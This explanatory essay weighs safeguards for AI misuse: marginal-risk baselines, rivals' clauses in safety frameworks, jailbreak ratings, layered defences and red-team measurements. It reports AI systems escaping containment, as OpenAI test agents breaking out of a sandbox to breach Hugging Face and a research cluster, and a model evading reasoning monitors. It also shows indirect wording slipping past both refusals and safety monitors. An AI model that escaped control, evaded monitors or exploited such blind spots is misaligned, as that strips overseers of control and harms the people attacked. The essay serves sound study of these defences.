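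Someone deciding whether a filter is worth its drawbacks needs to know how much risk this particular release would add, measured against a current baseline. Someone worried about where the industry is heading needs a fixed baseline, set at a time people remember, to measure how much more dangerous the world would be with this model than it was then.

### Rules that take account of rivals

Several developers have policy clauses that let them change their own requirements in response to a rival's behaviour. These clauses matter for models above the capability thresholds, which would otherwise need strong safeguards.

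OpenAI's clause, in the April 2025 framework that the company is now rewriting, applies if another frontier developer creates or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower its own requirements in that area on three conditions. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information that supports this claim.

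Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The framework doesn't apply the three conditions to that judgment.

Anthropic's equivalent, in its policy before February 2026, had a looser trigger, which let the company reconsider its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures, or was about to. In return, Anthropic promised to stay more conservative than that developer and to push for regulation. The third version of the policy depends more on what competitors do. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant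 lead over a competitor.

In the version of its framework current in mid-2025, Google said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It could also adjust its security levels for a model no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This condition is weak because a model that had been misused would also meet it if nobody had traced the misuse.

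The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code published in July 2025, makes a stricter comparison. A developer who signs it can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, notably by skipping independent outside evaluation. The reference model's own risks must be acceptable, so a rival's reckless release, which would trigger OpenAI's clause, could not serve as the reference. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards to compare the two. The new model must not create a materially different route to harm, score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, or have any known difference that would foreseeably increase the risk.

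Suppose a competitor publishes the weights of a model that could help make biological weapons, and people strip out its refusals within days. A hosted model with refusal training and no filter would still be more protective, so the promise in OpenAI's clause to stay more protective than the competitor would hardly limit how much protection a developer could drop. The real limit would be the clause's first condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

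### Rating jailbreaks by what they add

Marginal risk also determines how serious a jailbreak is under two recent proposals, both for cyberattacks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, modelled loosely on the system that security teams use to grade software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* describes its four scores, each from 0 to 3:

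| Score | 0 means | 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Attacks about as capable as those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
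| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The first score, capability gain, matters most in the rating. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what other tools already offer, the other scores hardly matter. For example, a jailbreak might get a model to help knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals can already buy that service, so the capability gain is zero unless the model does it better.

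According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum stresses that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless. It leaves such cases to a platform's usual policies and ordinary security practice, so it assumes that a developer already has these. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

Anthropic's draft scale, from July 2026, is very similar. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest of five grades, and the scoring stops there. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would be graded severe. A jailbroken model that does exactly the same thing today gets a grade of zero, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

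The grade is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first. A security team with ten reports should start with the jailbreak that gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. The grade is much less useful as a measure of how safe a model is, because it can fall while the model stays just as easy to misuse.

### Small steps and a large total

Suppose a company releases a model that raises the risk of some attack by 5 percent over the level before it. The company considers this acceptable. A second company then compares its own model with a world that includes the first one, finds another 5 percent, and releases as well. After *n* such releases the risk is

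$$R_n = R_0 \times 1.05^{\,n}$$

and since 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63, ten releases raise the original risk by 63 percent. The fifteenth would more than double it. Every release passes on its own. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep".

The harm formula shows where the increase goes. Write *p*₀ for a misuser's chance of success before any of the models, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for the chance after each release. The tenth developer reports only *p*₁₀ − *p*₉. Add up all ten reports and the terms in the middle cancel:

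$$(p_1-p_0)+(p_2-p_1)+\dots+(p_{10}-p_9)=p_{10}-p_0$$

The sum is the increase people actually live with, and it appears in none of the reports.

A defender of the argument can question whether every release adds risk. Ten interchangeable models would add hardly more than one, since a criminal needs only one of them. But developers seldom aim just to match the last model. The objection requires only that each new model be slightly more useful to a misuser than any before it, which is likely when companies compete to make more capable ones. A 63 percent increase is not necessarily alarming either, since a risk that began at one in a billion would still be tiny. However, a test that considers only the risk added by each release sets no limit on the total.

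Clauses that let a developer adjust its safety requirements in response to rivals' releases add another worry, because each developer can cite the others as justification. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's updated framework singled out its line about adjusting requirements when another company releases a high-risk system.

OpenAI's conditions prevent the simplest version of this race. If two companies each promise to stay more protective than the other, neither can keep citing the other to justify cutting its own safeguards. But both can cite a third company that has made no such promise, and lower their safeguards to just above its level. The least careful developer in the industry then sets the standard for the rest. The Forum also recognises that irresponsible releases could shift the baseline for everyone.

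### Ways to stop the total from growing

The most direct remedy is to measure added risk against a fixed baseline. If the ten developers had agreed that no model may raise the risk more than 20 percent above its original level, the first three models would have passed, with the total increase reaching 5, 10 and then 16 percent. The fourth would have brought it to 22 percent and needed stronger safeguards.

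Whichever company comes fourth has to add protections that the first three did without, although its model is only slightly more dangerous than theirs. If the third model is freely downloadable, most of the risk will remain whatever the fourth company does. For these reasons, the Forum doubts that companies could keep to a static standard without shared rules across the industry.

OpenAI and, before the third version of its policy, Anthropic tried to get the advantages of both approaches by using them at different stages. They judged whether a model was dangerous by comparison with the world at a fixed date, and let the current state of the world affect only the choice of safeguards. This prevents a company from declaring a model harmless on the grounds that its rivals' models are equally harmful. If it chooses weaker protection, it has to admit that the model is dangerous and defend that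 choice in public.

Another remedy is to keep a running total. 程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates have to include a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. With both on record, someone inside the company should be able to see the total that the ten separate reports don't show. To stop that total from growing, DeepSeek would also have to set a limit on it, and one company's records may miss much of the risk that other companies' models add. The Forum suggests that developers commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information about their safeguards for others to match them. That could keep standards from falling further, though it wouldn't reduce the risk that has already built up.

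Defenders of the marginal approach can also reply, without changing the baseline, that total risk depends on defences as well as models, and that defences improve. This is why Kapoor and colleagues assess the ease of defending against a new risk in a separate step. In the Log4Shell example, the grade fell to zero largely because defenders had learned to find the flaw, and an attacker with a jailbroken model is less dangerous now than one would have been in 2021.

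That reply works for software, where discovering a flaw usually leads to a repair, but not for a pathogen recipe. If ten models can already explain the recipe, an eleventh adds no marginal risk, yet nobody is better protected than before. A developer who cites a small added risk should therefore say why it is small. If defences have caught up, training alone may well be enough. If the only reason is that other models are just as dangerous, the harm remains and the developer shares responsibility for it.

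## The case for never relying on training alone

All three arguments for relying on training alone depend on estimates. Engineers who work with dangerous machinery usually assume that some of their estimates are wrong, so they add a second barrier in case the first one fails. This practice is called defence in depth, and people who oppose relying on training alone want AI developers to adopt it.

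### What a second layer buys

Suppose refusal training lets through 5 percent of harmful requests and a filter misses 10 percent. If the two fail independently, 0.5 percent of harmful requests get past both (0.05 × 0.10). Adding a mediocre filter therefore helps as much as cutting the failure rate of refusal training from 5 percent to 0.5 percent.

That can be worth paying for even when the harm is modest. In the earlier invented example, refusals stopped 95 percent of the casual misusers, and the rest still caused $50,000 of harm a year. This filter would reduce that to $5,000, so it pays for itself if it costs less than $45,000 a year, counting the trouble it causes legitimate users.

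The filter matters more if the 5 percent turns out to be wrong. If someone publishes a jailbreak that completely defeats the refusals, the filter is the only protection left, and an independent one still stops nine in ten harmful requests while the developer retrains the model.

OpenAI organises its account of frontier risk, published on 18 November 2026, around four layers: model alignment (the behaviour it trains into the model), sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. If one layer fails, the others should prevent harm, limit the consequences or alert staff in time to step in. Multiplying the layers' failure rates captures only the first of these benefits, because an alarm helps by letting the developer respond sooner. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

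For cyber misuse, OpenAI describes access controls, monitoring and hardened infrastructure as the foundation and adds refusal training on top of them.

### Context the model cannot see

Even a model that never broke its rules could still help people do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model's output is safe without knowing how someone will use it, and that the model usually lacks that information.

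Proponents' main example is phishing. A phishing email may just tell an employee that a deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. The model never sees the attachment, which is the malicious part, so to be sure of refusing phishing emails it would have to refuse to write any emails at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology and propaganda. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Propaganda can also work without false statements, and the two cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading information had about 50 times the impact of false information on social media. A propagandist could have a model summarise news stories accurately and add the misleading context afterwards.

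They allow exceptions for content that is a problem however it is used, such as sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text. They first included sexual images made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person depicted has consented. They still think refusing all nude images is worthwhile for a developer, because it inconveniences legitimate users much less than refusing all emails would.

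Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences placed where the harm happens, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also think a company that hosts a model can detect misuse more easily than it can train the model to prevent it. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps at the resulting disinformation campaign, while the model has to judge each request as it comes. Some people say alignment stops accidents but never intentional misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor don't go that far, and they don't claim that alignment is useless.

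This argument supports reviewing accounts much more than it supports the filter in the arithmetic above, because a filter that reads one conversation is missing the same context as the model. Email scanners also don't have to belong to the AI developer. Someone could accept everything in the essay and still publish a model protected only by its training, reasoning that the important defences are elsewhere.

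The essay's title is also broader than its examples support. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. Many people who misuse a model state their purpose, which gives the model the context it needs to refuse.

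### Models that act

A chatbot's bad answer usually does damage only if a person believes it or acts on it. An agent, a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, can act on its own mistakes, possibly over hundreds of steps that nobody reads. An error rate that is tolerable in a chatbot may therefore be too high for an agent.

Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports results from one of OpenAI's internal safety tests for models that operate a computer. Misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement, but if each task independently carried a 3.4 percent risk, an agent given 20 tasks would have about an even chance of at least one bad outcome:

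$$1-(1-0.034)^{20} \approx 0.50$$

Everyday tasks may well be safer than the ones in a safety test, but people give agents a great many tasks, and a single bad action can cause damage.

In July 2026 a group of agents did serious damage while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally. They escaped the environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data.

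Neither its training nor the sandbox had kept the model within bounds, and OpenAI wasn't running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on the test. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and its new rules treat training alone as insufficient too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, as well as monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. In its September guidelines for reinforcement learning, OpenAI called alignment training the first line of defence and added containment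 and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring would have helped. OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors running. Diario TI reports that the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it had already studied, and no outsider has published a check of it. A real case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

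The incident is poor evidence about weak chatbots without tools, which have no means of breaking into anything. OpenAI's own monitoring rules depend on a model's capability. Diario TI reports that they cover every tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra, but only most workloads for models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. A company that had decided never to rely on training alone, at any level of capability, would not have set these thresholds.

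The incident is more relevant to a weak model with wide access. Such a model might be bad at hacking and still delete a customer's files or send a thousand wrong invoices, because someone gave it the access to do so. Restricting its permissions would be a sensible second layer of protection even if the model were far below every capability threshold.

### When the layers fail together

The figure of 0.5 percent depends on the two layers failing independently. If the filter misses exactly the requests that the model is willing to answer, it adds nothing, however well it scores on its own. The correct calculation is

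$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model answers}) \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{model answers})$$

where the last term is the filter's miss rate among the requests that the model answers.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured that term. He took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all with the same intent. He gave each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

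He then ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four were text classifiers that read the request, and three read the target model's internal activity. Each used a threshold that flagged 1 percent of 10,000 harmless prompts. All seven caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered.

For the direct versions, where the model answered 11 percent, Karne's figures for the text classifiers allow a comparison between simple multiplication and what happened:

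| Classifier | Missed, of all requests | Missed, of those the model answered | Past both layers if independent | Past both layers in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 11% | 31% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 27% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 26% | 61% | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23% | 65% | 2.5% | 7.1% |

Joint failures were about 2.3 to 2.8 times as common as they would be if the two layers failed independently. If the filter in the opening example were as correlated with the model as Qwen3Guard, it would miss about 28 percent of the requests the model answers, and 1.4 percent would get past both layers. That is nearly three times the advertised 0.5 percent, but much better than the 5 percent that gets through with no filter.

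The indirect versions are more worrying because the model answered more than half of them, and even the best classifier missed 45 percent of those. About 24 percent of all the indirect requests therefore got past both layers. Karne attributes this to the model and the monitors both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. When he shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activity towards the pattern that blunt wording produces, without changing the text, the share of answered indirect requests it flagged rose from 26 percent to 100 percent.

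Adding more monitors of the same kind didn't help much. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered softer versions of them. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the best single monitor missed 153 of these, and all seven together missed 184.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of safety checks on agents' actions, points out that reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. They use the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. If two identical filters each miss 10 percent of requests and a fifth of those misses have a shared cause, at least 2 percent of requests will get past both. If the misses were independent, only 1 percent would.

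Underestimating the model may have been another kind of common cause in the July incident. A company that underestimates a model is likely both to build a weaker sandbox for it and to leave the monitors off, so layers that work in completely different ways can still depend on the same mistaken judgment.

A second layer could still help. Karne's seven monitors judged only the request, so a filter that reads the model's answer might do better. He also tested only single messages in English, so his results don't cover the account-level review that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Training a monitor can also reduce the shared weakness. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, it caught 89 percent of the answered indirect requests in a held-out set, up from 24 percent. But it also wrongly flagged about 9 percent of harmless prompts containing alarming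 words, up from 0.4 percent.

Monitoring can also become less effective as models improve. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does in some tests. He expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but accepts that for now, monitors that cover both reasoning and actions could still catch particular escape attempts.

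### What the layers cost

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which sounds like a fifth of all the company's computing power. OpenAI says the overhead varies widely between workloads. The system limits it by running lightweight detectors on everything and sending only suspicious activity, plus a random 5 percent of the traffic the detectors didn't flag, to investigators that use more computing power.

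At that rate, a company that spends $225,000 a year running a chatbot would pay $45,000 for monitoring, which is all the money the filter saves in the casual-misuse example. A simple text filter would probably cost much less than a system designed to watch frontier agents. But monitoring requires staff as well as computing power. When OpenAI's monitors raise a top-priority alert, staff from three teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. A company of five people can't provide that kind of response overnight.

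Adding layers also blocks more legitimate requests. If a model wrongly refuses 2 percent of them and a filter independently blocks 1 percent, nearly 3 percent are blocked in total. Each new layer multiplies the rate of missed harmful requests by a fraction, but its wrongful refusals roughly add to the existing ones. As with stricter refusal training, the extra refusals may outweigh the added protection for a model that can do little harm.

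A rule against ever relying on training alone would be hardest on publishers of open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters and monitors. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid most open-weight releases, including harmless ones, which would benefit large companies with hosted models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the safety views in the industry are genuinely held, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Their commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that a required protection prevents harm in the weaker models it would apply to, though it doesn't make the argument for protections beyond training wrong.

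### Where the two sides agree

The two sides agree most about a weak chatbot that stays on its developer's servers and has no tools. Both would keep the refusal training, though only for lesser harms, and neither has much reason to object to closing fraudsters' accounts. Someone who believes in layered protection can accept that such a chatbot doesn't need an investigator on call or a monitor that reads every word.

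Defenders and opponents of relying on training alone still disagree about what the developer must be able to prove. A defender thinks the release should be acceptable even if the account reviews stopped tomorrow, while an opponent wants the developer to keep them running and show that they work. The disagreement matters little for this chatbot, because a basic review of accounts is cheap. It matters much more once the developer gives the model tools, improves it to near a capability threshold, or publishes the weights.

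## Whom refusal training stops

Both sides accept that some people get past a model's refusals. They disagree about how many others give up, and therefore about how large *b* is for each class of misuser. A refusal is likely to put off a schoolboy writing insults but not an intelligence service.

### Three claims from 2023

Narayanan and Kapoor addressed this question with the philosopher Seth Lazar before they wrote their essay on phishing emails. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, 2023) makes three claims about RLHF and similar training, leaving aside filters that run on a separate model.

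They argue that training has largely solved the problem of chatbots giving ordinary users toxic text they didn't ask for. GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but it was unfit for the general public because an innocent opening like "Two Muslims walked into a" could lead it to produce bigotry. People can still get offensive text out of ChatGPT, but only by trying to.

Narayanan and colleagues call alignment pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget. A government can train its own model. A scammer can pay somebody to remove the refusals from an open model, or download one that someone has already altered. Narayanan and colleagues would therefore put the main defences where such people attack, as a later essay also recommends.

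Refusal training can stop everyday users who occasionally do harm, such as a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. According to one paper, "Regular people use products, not technologies", so this teenager won't install a model and tinker with it. The company behind the product can scan for known jailbreaks and enforce its terms of use, so training only has to make misuse more troublesome.

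Narayanan and colleagues think much of the alarm over jailbreaks comes from treating plain chatbots as a software security problem, where a single failure can be catastrophic and irreversible. They compare jailbreaks instead to failures of content moderation on social networks, which usually do little harm individually but can add up. They think a chatbot's safety training works better than most moderation because the model can recognise some harmful uses its developer never considered. But a chatbot with access to someone's email is a software security problem, since an attacker could trick it into handing over private data.

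If a plain chatbot's refusals fail, the essay's fallback is for the company to monitor its logs and block offenders. Because this is a system-level safeguard, the essay supports staying calm about jailbreaks but not relying on training alone.

Their scheme also has no obvious place for a person with little skill or money who keeps trying for weeks. Adding that person gives four groups:

| Group | Typical case | What a refusal mostly does |
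|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Someone who never wanted harmful text | Prevents the harm |
| Casual misuser | A teenager who wants bullying messages | Prevents the misuse, or sends the person to another tool |
| Persistent amateur | An unskilled criminal who tries for days or weeks | Causes delay, or sends the person to another tool |
| Determined adversary | A state espionage group | Very little, though it may block a particular task |

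### People who give up easily

Training has reduced accidental harm to people in a mental health crisis, who aren't trying to misuse a chatbot, but it hasn't solved this problem as thoroughly as Narayanan and colleagues thought it had solved toxic output. Even after OpenAI's 2025 update, some of its model's responses about suicide fell short of the company's standard.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) measured how well safety training works against deliberate harmful requests. They used three different methods to train each of three small pretrained models to refuse. The method that worked best on Llama 3.1 cut the model's rate of unsafe answers from 65.5 to 1.2 percent on 420 harmful prompts, some plain and others disguised in well-known ways. On 2,000 other prompts written to get past refusals, the rate fell only from 55.5 to 21.8 percent.

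A casual misuser who asks plainly would therefore rarely get an answer from this model, but one who collects jailbreaks and keeps trying would probably succeed. If each of five attempts had an independent 21.8 percent chance, at least one would work about 71 percent of the time:

$$1-(1-0.218)^5 \approx 0.71$$

The trained model also refused 34.4 percent of a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, up from 6 percent. Commercial developers can train more heavily than three academics can, so these rates don't carry over to their products. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating current methods as a "solved, reliable defense", particularly where security is critical.

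Fraud is a harder test of whether refusals make people give up, because fraudsters are after money. In *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the UK AI Security Institute reports more than 20,000 tests on 14 text models. The tests simulated romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft, by offenders ranging from non-technical individuals to organised groups. Law-enforcement experts helped write the marking scheme. Of the answers, 88.5 percent scored low for material an offender could use directly, and only 5 to 7 percent looked ready to use or showed specialist insight. Nearly all of that 5 to 7 percent came from open-weight models whose refusals someone had weakened or removed.

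The institute found no similar increase in help to fraudsters from larger or newer models, or from those with extended reasoning or web search. For this crime, whether a model refuses matters more than how capable it is, so a hosted model's refusals meaningfully limit the help fraudsters get from it. But altered models are widely available, and the institute didn't measure how many offenders switch to one. It also didn't test generated voices, images or video.

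Narayanan and colleagues expected casual users not to seek out altered models. This is doubtful for sexual images, since non-experts can already run tailored image models on a phone. The easier such tools are to use, the more often casual misusers switch to them after a refusal instead of giving up.

### Amateurs who keep trying

The clearest evidence about persistent amateurs comes from companies' reports on the users they ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that an AI model had generated.

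*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classifies what each had tried to do. Two thirds had used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, the strongest sign of a high-risk user.

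The researchers scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated at least medium risk rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The score measures how worrying a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

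Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so it accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score among these accounts. This weakens the distinction Narayanan and colleagues drew between people who can write code and people who can't. A person who can't write an attack program may now get a model to write it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude against European political parties, news outlets and think tanks. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic counted as targets. They also built a search engine for looking up members of a political movement by name, and filled it with tens of millions of stolen records. Anthropic believes that a year earlier,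 such a campaign would have required a team of skilled people.

These cases show that some amateurs get past Claude's refusals and other safeguards, but not what share of them do. Someone who gives up after two refusals doesn't become a case study, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Anthropic is also judging how much its own product contributed, using records that outsiders can't inspect.

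### A state-sponsored group and a commercial chatbot

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, which *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work on its own.

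The GTG-1002 attackers falsely told Claude that they were a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences, and Claude helped them. In Campbell's study of the student competition, defenders who truthfully claimed permission were refused more often. A model can't check such claims from the conversation alone. A company that hosts the model can at least ask for identification, and Anthropic now sends some requests that could serve attack or defence through a programme for verified security professionals.

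Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. It had used 30 recognised attack techniques, no more than some accounts they rated low-risk, and had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another and decide on its own what to do next. If a model with refusal training misjudges the purpose of such a project, it can do a great deal of harm before anyone notices. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen this way of working in every class of cyber attacker it investigated.

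The campaign supports Narayanan and colleagues' claim that training wouldn't stop well-funded adversaries, since Claude helped a state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, despite its training. But they also thought such adversaries wouldn't need a commercial chatbot because they could train their own models, yet GTG-1002 chose to deceive Claude instead. Operators whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage also used Claude, in a campaign against more than 20 organisations. These groups evidently found a leading hosted model worth the effort, so keeping them out would deny them something useful.

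How much a perfect refusal would deny attackers depends on the next-best model they could use. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A perfect refusal would therefore set an attacker back by roughly half a year of progress, or less if the gap keeps narrowing.

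A refusal can also block one part of an operation. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to stories based on anonymous sources. The refusal may have protected those people, but the propaganda continued until outside investigators tipped off Anthropic, which removed the account.

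### How long expert testers take

Professional testers can report how long they spent getting past a model's safeguards, which criminals rarely do. The UK AI Security Institute's testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These jailbreaks work on a wide range of harmful requests, and the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

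The institute compared how long an expert needed to defeat two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The expert defeated the older system in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The newer one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

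That improvement came after several companies added several layers of protection, including better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. The comparison doesn't separate their effects, so neither the filters nor the training can be credited with the whole 7 hours. A developer that relies on training alone can't assume that its model would hold out as long as the newer system.

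Protection in one area also doesn't extend to others. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute says that defeating different companies' latest models takes from about 30 minutes to 5 hours, but only about 10 minutes for requests that companies defend less heavily. The institute also found that more capable models weren't noticeably harder to jailbreak. Capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack, and the institute believes that the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters much more.

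Even 7 hours would not discourage a state espionage group. It might discourage a fraudster who can get the same text elsewhere, and it would almost certainly discourage a bored teenager. To judge how much protection 7 hours gives against particular attackers, a developer needs to know how long they are willing to try.

### From effort to an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to make that calculation for a hosted model. Their misuser is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer measures the obstacles this person would face in three steps:

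1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers what the novice would need to know.
2. Testers try to get the protected model to answer them. A grader compares each answer with what the model would give without safeguards, and the developer records how long the testers took.
3. The developer measures the effect of bans separately. Testers keep their accounts, but whenever they would have lost one, the developer adds the time it takes to get another. A different team works out how long that is by trying to get past the identity checks.

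The testers have to be at least as skilled and as well equipped as the novices. Clymer and colleagues would pay them large bonuses for success and wouldn't let them own shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

The steps produce a quantity *E*(*r*), the total time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests. If a novice can make use of *Q* answers a day, then *r* answers take *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded model. The safeguards lengthen the project without changing its chance of success at the end:

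$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

Here *p*_pre is the chance of success with the unguarded model, and *p*_post is the chance with the protected one. The developer then asks experts how long people would try before giving up.

The following example uses mostly invented numbers. Suppose a project needs 90 answers and the novice can use three a day, the limit Clymer and colleagues assume. With an unguarded model, the project takes 30 days and then has a 10 percent chance of success. Testers find that getting past refusals and filters adds 45 days and that bans add another 15. Refusals alone would add 10 days. Without any model, the project takes 100 days and has a 5 percent chance of success.

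Of 20 people who try each year, 8 would give up after 20 days, 10 after 60 days and 2 after 120 days. Each success does $50 million of damage.

| Situation | Days needed | People who last that long | Expected successes a year | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 2 | 0.1 | None |
| Unguarded model | 30 | 12 | 1.2 | $55 million |
| Refusals only | 40 | 12 | 1.2 | $55 million |
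| Refusals, filters and bans | 90 | 2 | 0.2 | $5 million |

Refusals alone stop nobody here. They lengthen every project by a third, from 30 days to 40, but nobody gives up between day 30 and day 40. If people's patience varied more evenly, refusals would stop a few of them. The same refusals could be very effective against someone who wants a single abusive message and will spend only ten minutes on it.

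If the company had set an acceptable limit of $10 million a year, it could release the model only with the filters and bans in place. That conclusion depends heavily on the guesses about patience. If the 10 people in the middle group would persist for 90 days instead of 60, the full set of safeguards would achieve nothing either.

Bans may also protect less than a test suggests. The hacktivist in Anthropic's 2026 report worked for a month using only access keys stolen from paying customers, and rotated them so that the activity blended in with the owners' own. A company's testers can't legally steal keys. Clymer and colleagues would have experts adjust the results for illegal methods, but that adjustment is another estimate rather than a measurement.

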